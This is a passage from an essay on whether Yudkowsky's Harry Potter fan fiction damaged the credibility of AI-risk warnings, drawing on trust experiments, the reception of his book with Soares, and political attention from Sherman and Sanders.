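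A later experiment, *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, varied the critic instead of the criticism. People trusted a scientist slightly less when the critic was an expert in the same subject (average trust 6.55) than when the critic's expertise was unrelated (7.05; *d* = 0.27). A critic's vested interest made no detectable difference, but participants had also noticed it less. If this carries over to AI, the roboticist Rod Brooks did more damage by calling the scenario in Yudkowsky's book "crap" than James Ball did with "yes, really".

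That experiment extends the 2018 study without replicating it. The closest replication is Barnes and colleagues' own second experiment, which used the same claims and criticisms. In a blog post about the findings, the researchers asked for studies with different materials and methods.

Mockery may also work differently from a plain accusation, because a joke about wizards can pass for a remark about someone's qualifications. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes two experiments on the idea that personal abuse seems less unreasonable when it looks like a question about someone's authority. But the participants rated how reasonable the abuse was, and people can find a joke unfair and still think less of its target.

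### Roon's "immune reaction"

On 13 September 2026, five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, someone asked on X why executives and engineers at AI companies so rarely engage with Yudkowsky and Soares. The poster wondered whether everyone had already discussed the arguments exhaustively or nobody took them seriously.

Roon, the OpenAI employee, answered that people didn't take them very seriously, then made the complaint about a "sex cult" and a "high horse". In the same posts, which Gyges reproduces, Roon added that Soares had looked "extremely at home" among the "crazies" on Tucker Carlson's show. Roon still takes Yudkowsky seriously, though with effort: "I have to psychologically tamp down my immune reaction."

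Roon's account is the best direct evidence that the community's reputation makes its arguments less persuasive, because Roon works at a leading AI company and is describing colleagues as well. But Roon doesn't mention fan fiction. The complaints are about sex, arrogance and the people Soares appeared with on television. People who build AI for a living also have a reason to prefer this explanation, since it is more comfortable to ignore a warning because the messenger is annoying than because heeding it would mean stopping work.

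Scott Alexander has described a milder version of the same problem. In Astral Codex Ten, he recalls that when he was choosing AI projects to fund, he asked MIRI why he should back "loosely-organized weird people" when other applicants had Harvard graduates or Geoffrey Hinton as a spokesman. MIRI answered that it offered "moral clarity". Alexander illustrates the weirdness with a sparkly top hat that one member of the group "cannot be convinced to stop wearing".

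When people bring up the fan fiction itself, they are usually predicting how someone else will react. The critic of the 2019 book grant, who was already involved in effective altruism, thought it would disenchant newcomers. The MIT students who credited HPMOR only in private seem to have expected their colleagues to think less of them for it. They know those colleagues, so their embarrassment is some evidence of a real stigma.

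First-hand accounts from people who dismissed AI risk because of HPMOR are much harder to find. They would be hard to find even if there were thousands of such people, because somebody who loses interest after one sentence has no reason to write about it later. Rose's survey, in which rationalist items drew more negative responses, couldn't include such people either.

Experts may also dismiss the warnings because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. Lack of exposure would explain this even if the Harry Potter fan fiction had no effect. But some of those experts may never have read the arguments because the fan fiction made the field look like a fandom, and the survey can't separate them from those who were just busy.

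### Hiding the story or owning it

Gyges thinks people in the field deny Yudkowsky's influence because nobody would take them seriously otherwise. In Gyges's account, people who took money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried deny being effective altruists, and effective altruists deny that Yudkowsky shaped their ideas about AI.

Gyges doesn't show that anyone coordinated this, and many people in AI safety do owe Yudkowsky little. But Barnes and colleagues' results suggest that hiding a connection is unwise. Having read Harry Potter fan fiction raises doubts about someone's judgement at most, while being caught concealing it raises doubts about their honesty, which did several times as much damage in the experiments.

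Yudkowsky has never hidden the story. His interview with Gretta Duleba came out just before the AI book, when a more cautious author might have avoided reminding reviewers of HPMOR.

Yudkowsky and Soares used endorsements from respected people to make their AI book more credible. In his announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares hoped that public figures would start talking about AI risk openly, so that nobody would feel they had to discuss it "in hushed tones". One supporter argued that endorsements would matter more than usual, because a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes people want to check whether the author is a crank. Jeremy Williams, who had been reading about AI all year for the environmental blog The Earthbound Report, began a review in November 2026 by saying that the book hadn't been on his list and that its title was hyperbolic. The title, which Yudkowsky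 and Soares chose in 2025, would have sounded just as extreme from an author who had never written fiction.

### The reception of the book

Yudkowsky and colleagues say the book's admirers included the television host Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It ranked seventh on the New York Times list for combined print and electronic nonfiction, and eighth in hardcover. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), it was available in seven other languages by June 2026, including Japanese, Korean and Bulgarian, with German and Mandarin editions due later that year.

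Penguin's page for the book quotes the actor Stephen Fry and the physicist Max Tegmark, who called it "the most important book of the decade". The page also lists it as a book of the year in The Guardian and the New Statesman. The New Statesman chose the book even though the magazine had published Watkins's verdict that Yudkowsky is not a serious person.

Other reviewers were split. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, Stephen Marche of The New York Times compared it to a Scientology manual, while David Shariatmadari of The Guardian found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". In Asterisk, a magazine close to the community, *More Was Possible* points out that roughly the first two-thirds of the book is the argument that Yudkowsky and others made mostly between 2005 and 2008, and that things have happened since. Yudkowsky hadn't started HPMOR in 2008, so this objection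 would apply even if he had never written it.

Newspapers covered the book despite the mockery of the fan fiction. The mockery may even have helped, since a man who wears a gold top hat and writes about wizards makes a livelier article than a cautious professor. Fans of HPMOR who took Duleba's advice to pre-order the book also helped push it up the bestseller lists, though nobody has published a count of them.

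### Sherman and Sanders

In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman of California held up the book at a congressional hearing and recommended it, saying that the title tells you everything. Supporters were delighted, but he didn't need persuading. *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026), from his office, reports that he had first raised the promise and peril of AI in a speech to UCLA graduates 21 years earlier, about five years before Yudkowsky posted the first chapter of HPMOR.

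Some people in AI safety were startled to learn that a congressman had been worrying about their subject for two decades. Nobody had looked for him because they had mostly ruled out political advocacy. This makes it harder to estimate how much the community's reputation has hurt it. Years of silence from Washington were partly due to advocates hardly trying, so they can't be attributed entirely to that reputation.

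Senator Bernie Sanders did meet Yudkowsky. On 4 February, his office announced in *Sanders to Meet with AI Leaders in California* that he would travel to California that month, and on 4 March he posted a video in which Yudkowsky appears among "leading AI experts". The meeting therefore probably took place in February, although people usually date it to March.

Congress paid far more attention in September, after Coxon resigned. Duncan counted more than two dozen members who said that month that something had to be done. In a response quoted by Common Dreams, Sanders stressed that the warning came from "the very people building this technology". The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) listed Hinton, Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra as the speakers for the 16 September briefing.

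Yudkowsky wasn't on the list, and his reputation may be the reason. But Sanders had good reasons to choose others anyway, since he had just heard from people inside the companies and could get a Nobel prizewinner. If Yudkowsky did seem too risky to put in front of senators, his Time essay about bombing data centres is a more likely reason than a novel he finished in 2015.

Sanders attracted some ridicule himself. XLE, an anonymous commenter on a discussion site, complained that the senator's video began with a "cult leader". In May, Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to his "descent into doomerism". The episode is about a panel with the physicist Tegmark, who is not known for fan fiction, so Sanders would have faced this ridicule even if HPMOR had never been written.

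### Why attention isn't trust

Bestseller lists rank books by weekly sales, which can't show who finished a book or agreed with it. James Ball, for example, read this one to explain what was wrong with it. Organisations can also pay for attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an eight-week fellowship, ending with an event in Berkeley, that required online video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs or the risk of catastrophe.

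Politicians can act on a warning they only half believe, so Sanders can call for caution about AI without trusting Yudkowsky. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him telling the Senate that the experts' fears may all be "misplaced", but that he would "rather be safe than sorry".

The same article cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. This comes closer to measuring belief, and it puts a rough limit on the damage among the public, because only about a third of Americans gave some other answer and most of them have probably never heard of HPMOR. The story could still have made the other two-thirds less worried than they would have been, or hurt the advocates' credibility with researchers and officials, who make up very little of a national poll's sample.

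A Harvard event about the book in March 2026 provides a small test of persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people taken before and after a talk, a conversation and questions. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or something comparable rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

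The newcomers were persuaded despite whatever they had heard about Yudkowsky. But they had chosen to spend an evening on his book, and half the audience already put the risk at 50% or more. People who thought the subject was a joke presumably didn't attend.

### A world without HPMOR

Nobody can know how much the story has hurt the credibility of warnings about AI, because nobody can observe how people would regard them if Yudkowsky had never written it. The rise in attention since 2023 doesn't settle the question, since the story existed both before and after the rise. Even if the story did real harm, better AI systems and warnings from insiders could easily have outweighed it.

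Without the fan fiction, critics would still have had plenty of other material. Near the start of his essay, Duncan lists the strangest things he found in and around the community, beginning with "a Harry Potter fanfic used as a recruiting pipeline". The list also includes workshops that former participants call coercive, a programme for breeding cleverer children, and a splinter sect whose members have been linked to six deaths. Removing the fan fiction would do little to reassure someone who read the rest of the list.

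Barnes and colleagues found that accusing a scientist of faking data did no more damage than pointing out an innocent flaw in the study. They suggest that one serious criticism may leave little trust to lose. If so, HPMOR does the most harm to Yudkowsky's credibility among people who know nothing else against him, such as a newspaper reader who gets one line of biography.

Without the story, the warnings about AI could have been more respectable but reached fewer people. Some researchers would have gone into other work, and Yudkowsky might have had too few readers to interest a publisher.

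Researchers could at least measure the effect of that one line of biography. They could give three groups the same summary of the case for AI risk and describe its author to the first group only as the founder of a research institute. The second group would also learn that he wrote Harry Potter fan fiction, and the third that he wrote a science fiction novel, which would separate contempt for fan fiction from doubts about novelists in general. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, each group needs about 16/*d*² people. For an effect as small as 0.1, that is

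16 / 0.1² = 1,600

in each group, or 4,800 in all. Barnes and colleagues paid their adult participants $2.75 each. At that rate the payments would come to $13,200, less than half of what the Long-Term Future Fund's managers wanted to spend on giving the novel away.
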